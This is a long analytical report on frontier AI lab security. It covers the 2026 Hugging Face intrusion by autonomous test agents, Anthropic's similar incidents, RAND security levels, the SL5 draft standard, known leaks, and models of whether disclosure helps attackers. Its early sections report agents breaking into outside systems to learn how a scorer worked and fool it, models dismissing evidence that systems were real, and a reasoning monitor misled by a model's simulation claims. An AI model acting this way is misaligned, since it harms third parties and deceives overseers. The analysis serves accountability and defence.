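Hugging Face published first, with less information about the culprit and more about the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the intrusion ended. The company said that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but that it did not know which model the system used. It also warned other defenders that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

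Hugging Face followed this with a 23-page technical timeline on 27 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, called it "extremely detailed". The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own announcement. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in an article headlined *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. At that point OpenAI had still not said when it realised that its models were responsible. A spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that a technical report would follow once the company finished its review.

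The August report answered that question and revealed the earlier warnings, which Hugging Face could not have observed. It is longer than Hugging Face's report but less technical. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that it is almost all text, with a timeline at the end, and that it lacks code from the attack, examples of the agents' messages, and the prompt (the instructions OpenAI had given the agents).

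The complaint about messages is fair for the technical report, but the summary OpenAI published the same day quotes many of them. Hugging Face's lines of code let outside specialists check parts of its account, while readers of OpenAI's report mostly have to accept the company's description. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, which is at least more specific than the 2024 reference to an unnamed consultancy.

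The agents' exact instructions remain unpublished, which is a more serious gap. OpenAI found in later experiments that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. If instructions make that much difference, outsiders need to know what the original ones permitted. Wijk and colleagues report that they told each agent to use only one intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

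The independent report has three authors, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the chains of thought. They could not run the main model themselves or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. It could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators say that no redaction removed information important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. One redaction they note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

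OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues checked this account and found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's summary for general readers also says that many agents kept going after they had the answers.

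The independent report does not, however, assess the security redesign, so it provides no evidence on whether the new network would be secure. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. It also left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Another weakness the authors acknowledge is that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, because there was far too much for three people to read. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They did not notice it lying, but they caught ordinary errors and expect that others remain.

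A detailed report on one incident also doesn't show that a company reports every incident. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that other OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It found three incidents in an outside company's misconfigured test environment and disclosed them on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

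Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests but missed some in which the model was online. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed records that had gone unnoticed since January, about seven months earlier. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It published the full record of the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5, so that others could check its analysis.

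That case suggests that the kind of monitoring in OpenAI's redesign can be misled. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reviews models' reasoning after the event, on the records of the incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because, like the model, it accepted as true the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. OpenAI's system examines actions as well as reasoning, which may make it harder to mislead in this way.

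Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models while it added protections. It has since agreed to an investigation by METR with broader terms than the one at OpenAI: an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. Meta, too, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

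## How secure do outside assessors think the labs are?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. RAND meant SL3 to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not states. Reuters summarized the report but could not verify it. The summary appears in the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

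"At or just below" includes both labs at SL3, which should probably withstand an attack by a crime syndicate, and labs below it, which might not. Nobody has published the reviews, so outsiders don't know when the reviewers did the work or which measures each company lacked.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow research. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and lend the labs its experts.

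Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Faisal reports that she saw a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they spend on security. The size of that mismatch is hard to check. The closest public figure is probably Anthropic's 2025 count, which put 5.2% of its employees in security or related roles before it moved product engineers into that work.

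### What an assessor can learn from outside

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews. It said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal.

Outside assessments are seriously limited because an outsider can't see how many accounts can open the weights, how low the bandwidth limit is, or whether anyone reads the alerts overnight. In its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels, and the "might" suggests that the researchers did not know.

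Outsiders can learn about a lab's security by reading what it publishes, including job advertisements and incident reports, and by talking to its staff. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs in 2024. It concluded that some top labs had what The Washington Times (2024) called "pitiful" protection against espionage. Interviews can reveal bad habits that no document mentions, though unhappy employees may be more willing to talk than satisfied ones.

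Outsiders can also try to break in, if the lab allows it. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes one such break-in, which was part of a bug-hunting programme. A successful attack proves that a weakness existed, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the lab is secure.

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a single missing measure shows that a lab falls short of SL3, and an outsider may be able to find one. Confirming that a lab has reached SL3 requires checking every measure, and most of them are visible only from inside. A review without internal access could therefore support a rating of "below SL3" fairly well, but a rating of "at SL3" would be more of a guess, which could be too generous as easily as too harsh.

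Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report also supports much of the rating. Sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can get access to weights, were still out of scope. Since RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, Anthropic was not claiming all of SL3. It was not claiming SL4 either, because it excluded states with new chains of zero-days and said no leading developer could stop them. Faisal writes that Anthropic called its security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 "not good enough". Mehta's narrower version, that the security was insufficient against those particular attackers, fits the stated scope better.

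Anthropic's complaint about RAND's method is fair, but the company hasn't given a reason to think RAND's conclusion was wrong. It could settle the matter by letting an outside assessor review its security. The Jerusalem Post reports that on the day the story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures, and a security review would need similar access.

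OpenAI's rating is harder to check because the company has not said which attackers it expects to stop. The July incident is some evidence for a low rating, since agents without state backing gained administrator access to a research cluster. But OpenAI began redesigning its research environment in August, and a review based on earlier information would miss any improvement.

There is no agreed test for SL3, because RAND did not intend its lists to be used that way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that labs must either treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise controls "without a consistent, proven basis" for assessing them. The field also has no common terms for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. Two competent reviewers could therefore look at the same lab and disagree about its level.

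Work on such a test has started. The agenda of a July workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on a data-centre security framework from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. NIST has since released a draft analysis of threats and gaps in AI data centres, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### The distance from SL3 to SL5

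The most detailed account of what the labs are missing comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 to work out how a lab could reach RAND's top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of its standard, acknowledges contributions from security staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer. Contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents, but their involvement suggests that the labs' security teams know quite well what they don't yet have.

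The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it adds instructions for AI labs to existing controls. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to authorise certain actions and lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay applies this control to operations on weights and to the keys that protect them, and requires one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian.

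The draft's 43 measures are only the ones that take years to prepare. A lab at SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lab would need the right buildings, chips and people before switching, but would not have to work under the full restrictions until then.

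In 2024 OpenAI complained that "airgap" was an underspecified term, and Thiergart and colleagues give it a specific meaning. Their SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, though it can link several sites through encrypted lines. Two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each line, in case one has a flaw. Inside the network are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and every system that uses them directly. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

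The enclave also has a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data. Anthropic's limits rest on the same idea, but the draft's limit is meant to hold even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. This could be very awkward for a lab that trains one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange updates constantly. The draft suggests that disks could carry updates between sites once a day, but acknowledges that training of this kind may prove infeasible. It does not set the size of the limit.

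#### Buildings

Any room with access to protected systems must meet a version of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors, and wireless devices are banned. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers emit, because a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from them.

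The racks that hold the weight systems need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels across most radio frequencies, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. A small gap can ruin this shielding, and a data centre full of AI chips needs many openings for power, cooling and cables. To add the shielding later, a lab might have to shut down the building and take much of it apart. The site also matters, because for some kinds of storage guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

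#### Chips

In an ordinary server, the main processor and its operating system control the AI chips, so an intruder who takes over the server can usually read the data on the chips. Under the SL5 draft, the AI chip instead controls what the server can read, decrypts the weights only inside itself, and encrypts anything it sends to another chip. It has an identity key installed at the factory and won't run unsigned code, even on the server administrator's command.

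Chips on sale when the task force wrote the draft did only part of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, relied on the server's main processor for some of the protection, and commercial chips were not designed to resist physical attacks. Another unsolved problem is that an intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks data.

The features needed to close these gaps have to be in the chip's design before "tapeout", when the chipmaker sends the finished design for manufacture. A lab can't add them later with a software update. A lab that wants suitable chips in 2028 therefore has to persuade the chipmaker years earlier, and the chipmaker's other customers may not want to pay for tamper protection.

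#### Staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter a protected room unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there together. Keeping two people in a room around the clock would take more than eight full-time posts, before allowing for holidays or illness. Visiting technicians need an escort from the small top-level group.

All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and those at the two highest levels also have interviews. But a company cannot search government intelligence files, and some state laws restrict how it may monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that private vetting may not be enough against a determined state, in which case labs would need classified contracts or new legislation. A lab can't arrange either in the six months the task force allows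 for switching to SL5. The lab would also have to decide what to do about valued researchers who fail the vetting or refuse it.

#### Whether the plan is fast enough

A lab that met the target of 2028 or 2029 could still be too late. According to the draft, SL5 is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research, because a state would badly want that lab's model. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path, labs will probably be too late.

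Outside assessment is still weak at SL5. Government agencies accredit their own secure rooms, but under the draft, a lab's chief security officer or site security manager would certify the lab's rooms. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification means much.

Even government-grade protection has limits. The day the Financial Times story came out, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post notes that Reuters could not verify this report either. If it is accurate, a lab that copied the agencies' methods could still be breached.

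### Known thefts and leaks

Ratings are judgements about possible attacks. Few actual attacks and mistakes are publicly known, and most of these concern know-how, documents or code.

| Incident | What got out | How long it took to become public |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Employees' discussions of the company's technology | More than a year |
| Copying by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, from May 2022 | More than 500 files on AI chips and data-centre software | 22 months after the first upload |
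| Anthropic's unpublished website files, March 2026 | Drafts, including an announcement of Claude Mythos | Unknown, since the files may have been open for some time |
| Anthropic's Claude Code package, March 2026 | The source code of its coding tool | Hours |
| Contractors' misuse of an Anthropic key, spring 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview, but no weights | About four months after Anthropic learned of it |

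The OpenAI hacker got into a forum where employees discussed their work, but not into the systems on which the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that no customer data was lost and that the hacker was probably a private individual. In June 2024 it published its outline of research security without mentioning the intrusion, which The New York Times first reported that July. The controls in the outline guard clusters and files, so most of them would not have protected a discussion forum. The "tenting" that OpenAI reportedly introduced by 2025 comes closer to doing so, because it limits how much an intruder can read with any one stolen account.

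Ding was an insider with a legitimate login. According to US prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He did this for about a year, and Google began questioning him only in December 2023. He was indicted in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

A list of approved destinations would probably have failed here, since Google laptops routinely connect to Google's cloud. A few hundred documents would have been too small a transfer to trigger bandwidth limits. Of the measures Google now gives as examples, the insider-risk team is the most relevant, but Google's framework came out after the theft. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The interlocking doors in the SL5 draft are meant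 to prevent this kind of badge sharing, so they are a more reasonable control than they sound.

Anthropic exposed internal material twice in March 2026 through its own mistakes rather than a break-in. It left unpublished website material in a data store that anyone could search, and Fortune reported on the contents. Days later, it accidentally released a public software package containing a file that let people reconstruct the source code of Claude Code. The ASL-3 controls protect model weights, so they did not cover these mistakes in publishing and product release. The mistakes are weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, but they show that a company with more than 100 controls around its most valuable files can be careless with other valuable files.

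The contractors' case raises the most concern about detection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip in April, after the route had been open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was running there without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic reacted quickly once it knew, but its own monitoring had not detected the problem. The public learned of the incident from the August risk report. thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing much more in that report than it had to, but is reassured only assuming that it did not leave out the worst.

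### Why a short list is weak evidence

Weights have leaked too. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In early 2024, someone at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks became known quickly because the people responsible posted the files for anyone to download.

An intelligence service that stole a lab's files would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so no missing file would alert the lab. The public hears about a theft if the thief publishes the files, a prosecutor brings charges, a journalist finds a source or the lab discloses it, but a successful theft by a state may involve none of these.

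How much we can infer from the absence of publicly known thefts depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Let *p* be the chance that someone stole a lab's weights in a given period, before considering the public record, and *q* the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If no theft is publicly known, the chance that one happened anyway is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). Suppose *p* is 20%. The chance falls to about 2% if *q* is 90%, but only to about 18% if *q* is 10%, in which case the lack of public reports is almost no evidence that the weights weren't stolen.

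Both values of *q* are invented, but the lower one is probably closer to the truth for states, since RAND's experts said few state attacks become public. The OpenAI and Google cases took more than a year to surface, even though the first involved a presumed amateur and the second an employee who uploaded files under his own name. A theft from the summer of 2026 could easily still be secret in December. The labs themselves may not know about a theft, since Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some activity on sensitive clusters.

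The lack of publicly reported thefts is somewhat better evidence about criminals. A gang that stole a leading model would want to make money by demanding a ransom or selling copies, and either would be hard to keep secret for long. No such case has become public, which fits with labs being somewhere near SL3. It could also mean that few gangs have tried, because running a stolen model takes expensive hardware and customer records are easier to sell.

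## Does publishing a security design help attackers?

The known thefts provide little evidence on this question because the intrusion into OpenAI's forum and Linwei Ding's copying at Google both happened before either company had published much about protecting its models. The arguments for and against secrecy come from older work on ciphers, software and military bases, and some apply to a research cluster better than others.

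### Ciphers and company networks

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. The mathematician Claude Shannon later made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system". As Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* explains, all the security should then come from the key, the secret value that turns a scrambled message back into a readable one.

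This works for ciphers because a key is small, random and easy to replace. If an enemy steals one, the owner picks another and keeps using the same cipher. Outsiders can also attack a published cipher for years without putting anyone's messages at risk, and people have some reason to trust one that survives.

Unlike a cipher, a company network has no single key that keeps it secure. An intruder may not need any of its passwords if a program has a flaw, a permission is badly written or an employee takes bribes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got online through a package service that they were allowed to contact, and changing a password would not have closed that route. Outsiders also can't study a copy of a lab's cluster the way they can study a cipher. Engineers change the cluster daily, so a test in March may miss a hole that someone opens in April.

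Kerckhoffs's advice is still useful to labs when they design systems. Engineers leave for competitors, and suppliers know a lot about their customers' systems. A lab should assume that a capable attacker knows roughly how its cluster works, and should avoid any control that would fail if a former employee described it. But the lab doesn't have to publish the design. Keeping it secret can be one more obstacle to attackers, as long as the lab doesn't depend on it.

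### When secrecy stops working

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tries to reconcile the cryptographers' view with the soldiers' view that careless talk gets people killed. He asks separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and the combinations of answers give four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
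|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the facts are already widely known | Open source: many people find and fix flaws |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the enemy learns where the traps are | Information sharing: a warning reaches both sides |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against an attack that happens only once. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next will walk around it if the first survived or had friends watching. How long the pit stays useful depends on how often people attack, how much they learn each time and whether they tell one another.

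Computer attackers can usually send thousands of probes to a firewall from another country at almost no cost, see which ones get through and post the results online. If a defender relies on hidden tricks, attackers will discover them one by one. Swire noted that in 2001 the US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

He allowed for two exceptions. A hidden camera, unlike a pit, doesn't reveal itself when it works, so attackers may learn nothing about it even after many attempts. This supports OpenAI's decision to withhold the details of its detection. A defender can also fill in old pits and dig new ones at random, which makes earlier knowledge of their locations useless. Anthropic's decoy systems could work like this if it moves them often enough. Disclosing where the decoys are would help attackers much more than disclosing that they exist, which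 gives away little.

Swire found that disclosure does the most good when many outsiders use a system and nobody can reach them privately or order them to install a fix, as with a popular web browser. A lab's cluster has one owner, who knows the people defending it and can tell them what to do, so its particular settings are closer to the military case. The products it runs on, such as Kubernetes and gVisor, are closer to the public domain or open source cases because their code and security advice are public. A single post can therefore contain facts from several cells of the table.

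Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, thought the comparison with physical security was wrong. He asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and then whether Swire would notice a stolen chair. The objection exposes a weakness in the idea that both sides learn from repeated attacks, though it doesn't defeat the model. An attacker sees the result of nearly every probe, while a defender learns only from the probes that somebody notices.

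### Does openness help both sides equally?

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, asked the narrower question of whether making flaws easier to find helps attackers more than defenders. He showed that under certain assumptions it helps both equally.

His argument starts from how testing improves software. Testers find the obvious bugs first, developers remove them, and the remaining bugs take longer to find. After *t* hours of testing, the rate at which someone would hit another bug is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the rate.

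Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers have the code and the attackers don't, the attackers' rate falls from *K*/*t* to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also work without the code, their *t* hours of testing find only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours would with it, so more bugs remain. The attackers' rate is then (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ), which is *K*/*t* again, because hiding the code has hindered the testers as much as the attackers.

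A research cluster doesn't meet the main condition. The lab's engineers know the design whether or not the lab publishes it, so secrecy slows only outsiders, as in the version where the attackers' rate falls by a factor of λ. Publication would have to attract a lot of useful testing to make up for losing that advantage. Readers of a blog post can criticise the design and look for bugs in gVisor, but most have no permission to test the cluster itself.

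Anderson did not think the symmetry would hold in practice, even for ordinary software. Attackers can concentrate on one neglected component, while defenders have to protect them all. Suppliers may also delay acting on reports of flaws. His team once gave a company nine months before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Attackers have the greatest advantage when a system has many rare bugs. In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. With so many bugs, an attacker finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Secrecy that makes the attacker's search ten times longer is worth having in such a system, even though it doesn't remove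 any bugs.

### Reveal, hide or mislead

An attacker may read what a defender has published and then decide whether to attack at all. Neither Swire's table nor Anderson's formula covers this case. Game theorists have studied it mostly for governments protecting possible targets of terrorism. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) ask whether a defender who moves first should disclose correct information about its defences, incorrect information or none.

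Whether publishing a security design helps attackers depends on what they already know. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) finds that a defender should tell the truth if the attacker knows everything else about it and honesty costs no more than secrecy or deception. If the defender has private information, such as how well its defences work or how much the target is worth, secrecy or deception can be the better choice because it may make a valuable or weak target seem not worth attacking.

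A simplified, one-round version of their model shows how. They set the chance that an attack succeeds at 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the strength of the defence. Suppose that an attack costs 30% of what the attacker would gain from success. A strong lab with *e* = 3 can be robbed 25% of the time, so attacking it doesn't pay. A weak lab with *e* = 1 can be robbed 50% of the time, so attacking it does. (The numbers are invented.)

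If no lab publishes anything, the attacker can only go by the average chance of success across labs. When 90% of labs are strong, that average is 27.5% and the attacker attacks none of them, so a weak lab is safe as long as it stays quiet. When only half are strong, the average is 37.5% and the attacker attacks them all. A strong lab should then publish convincing evidence of its strength, and once it does, the attacker will start to suspect that the labs that stay silent are weak.

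An attacker should learn little from a security claim that a weak lab could easily copy, such as xAI's statement that it is secure against motivated criminals. A description of how a lab's controls work is better evidence because it is harder to fake, but it may also help the attacker get past those controls.

Zhuang and colleagues' full model covers several rounds, and in each the defender chooses between lasting investments and short-term measures such as patrols. Deception lasted only one round when the attacker could see the previous round's defences, but it could last longer when the defences could stay hidden. The model is too complicated to solve in general, so these results come from numerical examples with two types of defender. They show that secrecy can benefit the defender, but they don't include an estimate of how often it does.

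Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) add a reason for caution about publishing when a defender might misjudge what the attacker wants. In their model, a government that reveals its defences may overspend on the wrong targets and leave others open. If it keeps its defences secret, it spreads protection over all the targets, so a misjudgment does less harm. An attacker who wants training methods more than weights could take the narrow scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard as a hint about where to look.

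Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled cyber deterrence and found that signalling defensive strength can discourage attackers. They also found conditions in which a defender does better by provoking more attacks, partly because the defender then retaliates against the wrong party less often. Labs don't retaliate, so only the first finding is of much use to them.

Outright deception would in any case be a bad policy for a lab's public statements, because it would also mislead customers, regulators and employees, who read the same posts as the attackers. The models leave these readers out. Decoy files on the cluster don't have this problem, since they deceive only people who shouldn't be there.

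### A break-even case

Suppose publishing a design raises an attack's chance of success by a fraction *r*, and the fixes it prompts then lower that chance by a fraction *f*. The new chance is the original one multiplied by (1 + *r*)(1 − *f*), so the lab gains if that product is below 1, which happens when *f* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*).

If the published details raise the attacker's chance of success by 20% (*r* = 20%), the fixes have to lower it by more than about 17%. If the details double the attacker's chance, the fixes have to halve it. For a statement of general principles, *r* may be close to zero, so almost any improvement would be enough.

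Only fixes that the lab would not have made without publishing count towards *f*, so a repair already planned for next month is excluded. Some of the fixes that count are made before publication, because a lab that has to describe its controls may improve them first. Attackers then have no time between publication and repair in which to exploit those flaws.

The formula leaves out timing, which can change the result. An attacker can use the details on the first day, while fixes take weeks or months. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 30%, the attacker's chance is 1.2 times the original until the lab makes the fixes and 0.84 times afterwards. If the details stay useful for two years and attacks come at a steady rate, the lab gains only if it finishes the fixes within about ten and a half months. The company that spent nine months in internal debate would have had about six weeks left.

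The formula also leaves out any change in the number of attacks. Publication might deter some attackers or attract others, and either effect could easily be larger than *r* or *f*. The formula uses one value of *r* for all attackers, although a detail that saves an amateur a month may save an intelligence service no time. It also omits the benefits to other labs and the public.

Nobody has measured *r* or *f* for an AI lab. The calculation is still useful for comparing kinds of detail, because some plainly have a high *r* and are unlikely to prompt a fix.

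### What different details are worth to an attacker

| Published detail | What it saves an attacker | Where else an attacker could find it | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, such as least privilege | Almost nothing | Any textbook | Hardly at all |
| Product names, such as gVisor | Time spent working out what the lab runs | Job advertisements, suppliers, former staff | Years for the product, weeks for the version |
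| Thresholds, such as the volume of data that sets off an alarm | Guesses that might give the attacker away | Usually only from insiders | As soon as someone changes the setting |
| Detection rules | Trial runs on the real system | Suppliers' manuals, if the lab uses standard rules | Days to months |
| Named gaps | The search for a way in | Probing, if the gap is visible from outside | When the lab closes the gap |

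Product names are the most common of these details in OpenAI's 2024 post. An attacker who knows that a lab uses gVisor can download it and practise attacks on their own computers, where failed attempts set off no alarms. One who knows that staff log in through Entra ID can build a convincing copy of the login page. But these products are popular and an attacker could have guessed most of them, so publishing the names mainly removes doubt. The exact versions and settings would be much more useful to an attacker, and OpenAI left those out.

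Job advertisements can reveal more than a security post does. OpenAI's advertisement for an engineering manager, for example, revealed more about leftover standing access than the 2024 post did. A lab misdirects its effort if its security team checks blog posts but its recruiters can write freely about unfinished work.

How much an attacker gains from knowing a threshold depends on whether it is a hard limit or triggers an alarm. A hard limit on outgoing data still restricts an attacker who knows the number. Keeping it secret adds little, since anyone on the cluster can find out how fast data leaves by sending some.

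Publishing an alarm threshold helps attackers because they risk getting caught if they try to find it by testing. Suppose a lab's system raises an alert when a job sends out more than 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who knows this can send 19 gigabytes a day and copy 2 terabytes in about 105 days. Without knowing the limit, the thief might send only 2 gigabytes a day to be safe and need 1,000 days, or try 100 and get caught on the first day.

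Response times are a harder case. OpenAI's 30-minute target for responding to alerts lets outsiders hold the company to a standard, but it also gives an intruder a rough idea of how much time they have to steal something. The risk is probably small as long as other controls limit the connection, because the intruder then can't do much in 30 minutes.

The case for publishing is weakest for detection rules. An attacker who has a copy of a rule can adjust a program on their own computer until the rule no longer catches it. Outsiders could suggest improvements, but a lab can get those privately from a few specialists. Disclosing that detection exists, and roughly which systems it covers, does less harm than disclosing what triggers it.

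The danger of disclosing a security gap depends on how precisely a reader could locate it. Knowing that Anthropic's monitoring has gaps on sensitive clusters would help an intruder, who would still have to find them. A list of the unmonitored machines would show exactly where they are. Anthropic seems to have chosen a level of detail between these two when it redacted the caveats to its controls but disclosed how many caveats there were.

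A lab can avoid most of the danger by closing a security gap before describing it, but other companies may have the same gap. OpenAI had already removed the shared package service from the affected environment when it published its August report on how agents had misused the service. The report was probably less useful to thieves targeting OpenAI than to those targeting any lab that still ran something similar.

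### Criminals who choose and states that don't

A criminal gang that wants money can choose whichever company looks easiest to rob. Convincing evidence that a lab has strong security may therefore send the gang elsewhere, while evidence of weakness may attract it. Deterring the gang helps the lab but not necessarily anyone else, because the gang may attack a hospital instead.

A state that wants a particular lab's newest model has already chosen its target, so learning that the lab is well protected will affect how large an operation it mounts more than whether it mounts one. It also gains less from ordinary published technical details than other attackers do, because it has the resources to discover them itself.

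Going by RAND's figures, a published list of product names would save a lone professional a much larger share of the work than it would save a state. Suppose the list saves one specialist two weeks. That is a third of the effort for a professional who works alone and can spend six weeks on the job. A standard state operation has about 100 specialists for a year, or some 5,200 working weeks, so the list saves it about 0.04%. Keeping product names secret therefore mostly hinders amateurs and lone professionals, whom a lab's other controls ought to stop anyway.

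States may benefit more than other attackers from the gaps that labs admit, because they have the patience and money to exploit them. Anthropic's risk report excludes insiders with access to weights from the threats it covers. This could encourage an intelligence service to recruit one, although intelligence services already know they can bribe insiders.

A state can also combine a lab's posts with stolen documents and conversations with former staff. A detail that looks harmless by itself might show which of two stolen network diagrams is current. Labs can't easily judge this risk because they don't know what the state already has. Still, such details become less useful to the state each time the lab changes its systems, which is a reason to publish old designs before new ones.

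Keeping detection capabilities secret helps most against state attackers. A state agency that has spent months developing a zero-day doesn't want an unexpected alarm to expose it, so it may hold back if it can't tell what the lab would detect. This is close to Swire's first-time attack, in which hidden defences work best.

### Do companies that disclose more get hacked more?

The best evidence comes from American companies' annual reports, which describe security much more vaguely than OpenAI or Anthropic do. In *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (2009; revised journal version 2013), Wang, Rees and Kannan collected the security risks that companies described in these reports between 1997 and 2008. They compared 62 companies that later had a breach in the news with 62 randomly chosen companies that had none.

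Many of the companies had written nothing about security, which left 77 statements. Wang and colleagues used software to group these by wording, then tested whether the groups were associated with breaches. About 80% of the statements in one group came from companies that later had a breach, compared with 25% in the other. The group with fewer breaches used more words for actions, such as "prevent" and "implement", while the other mostly named things that might go wrong, such as disasters and interruptions.

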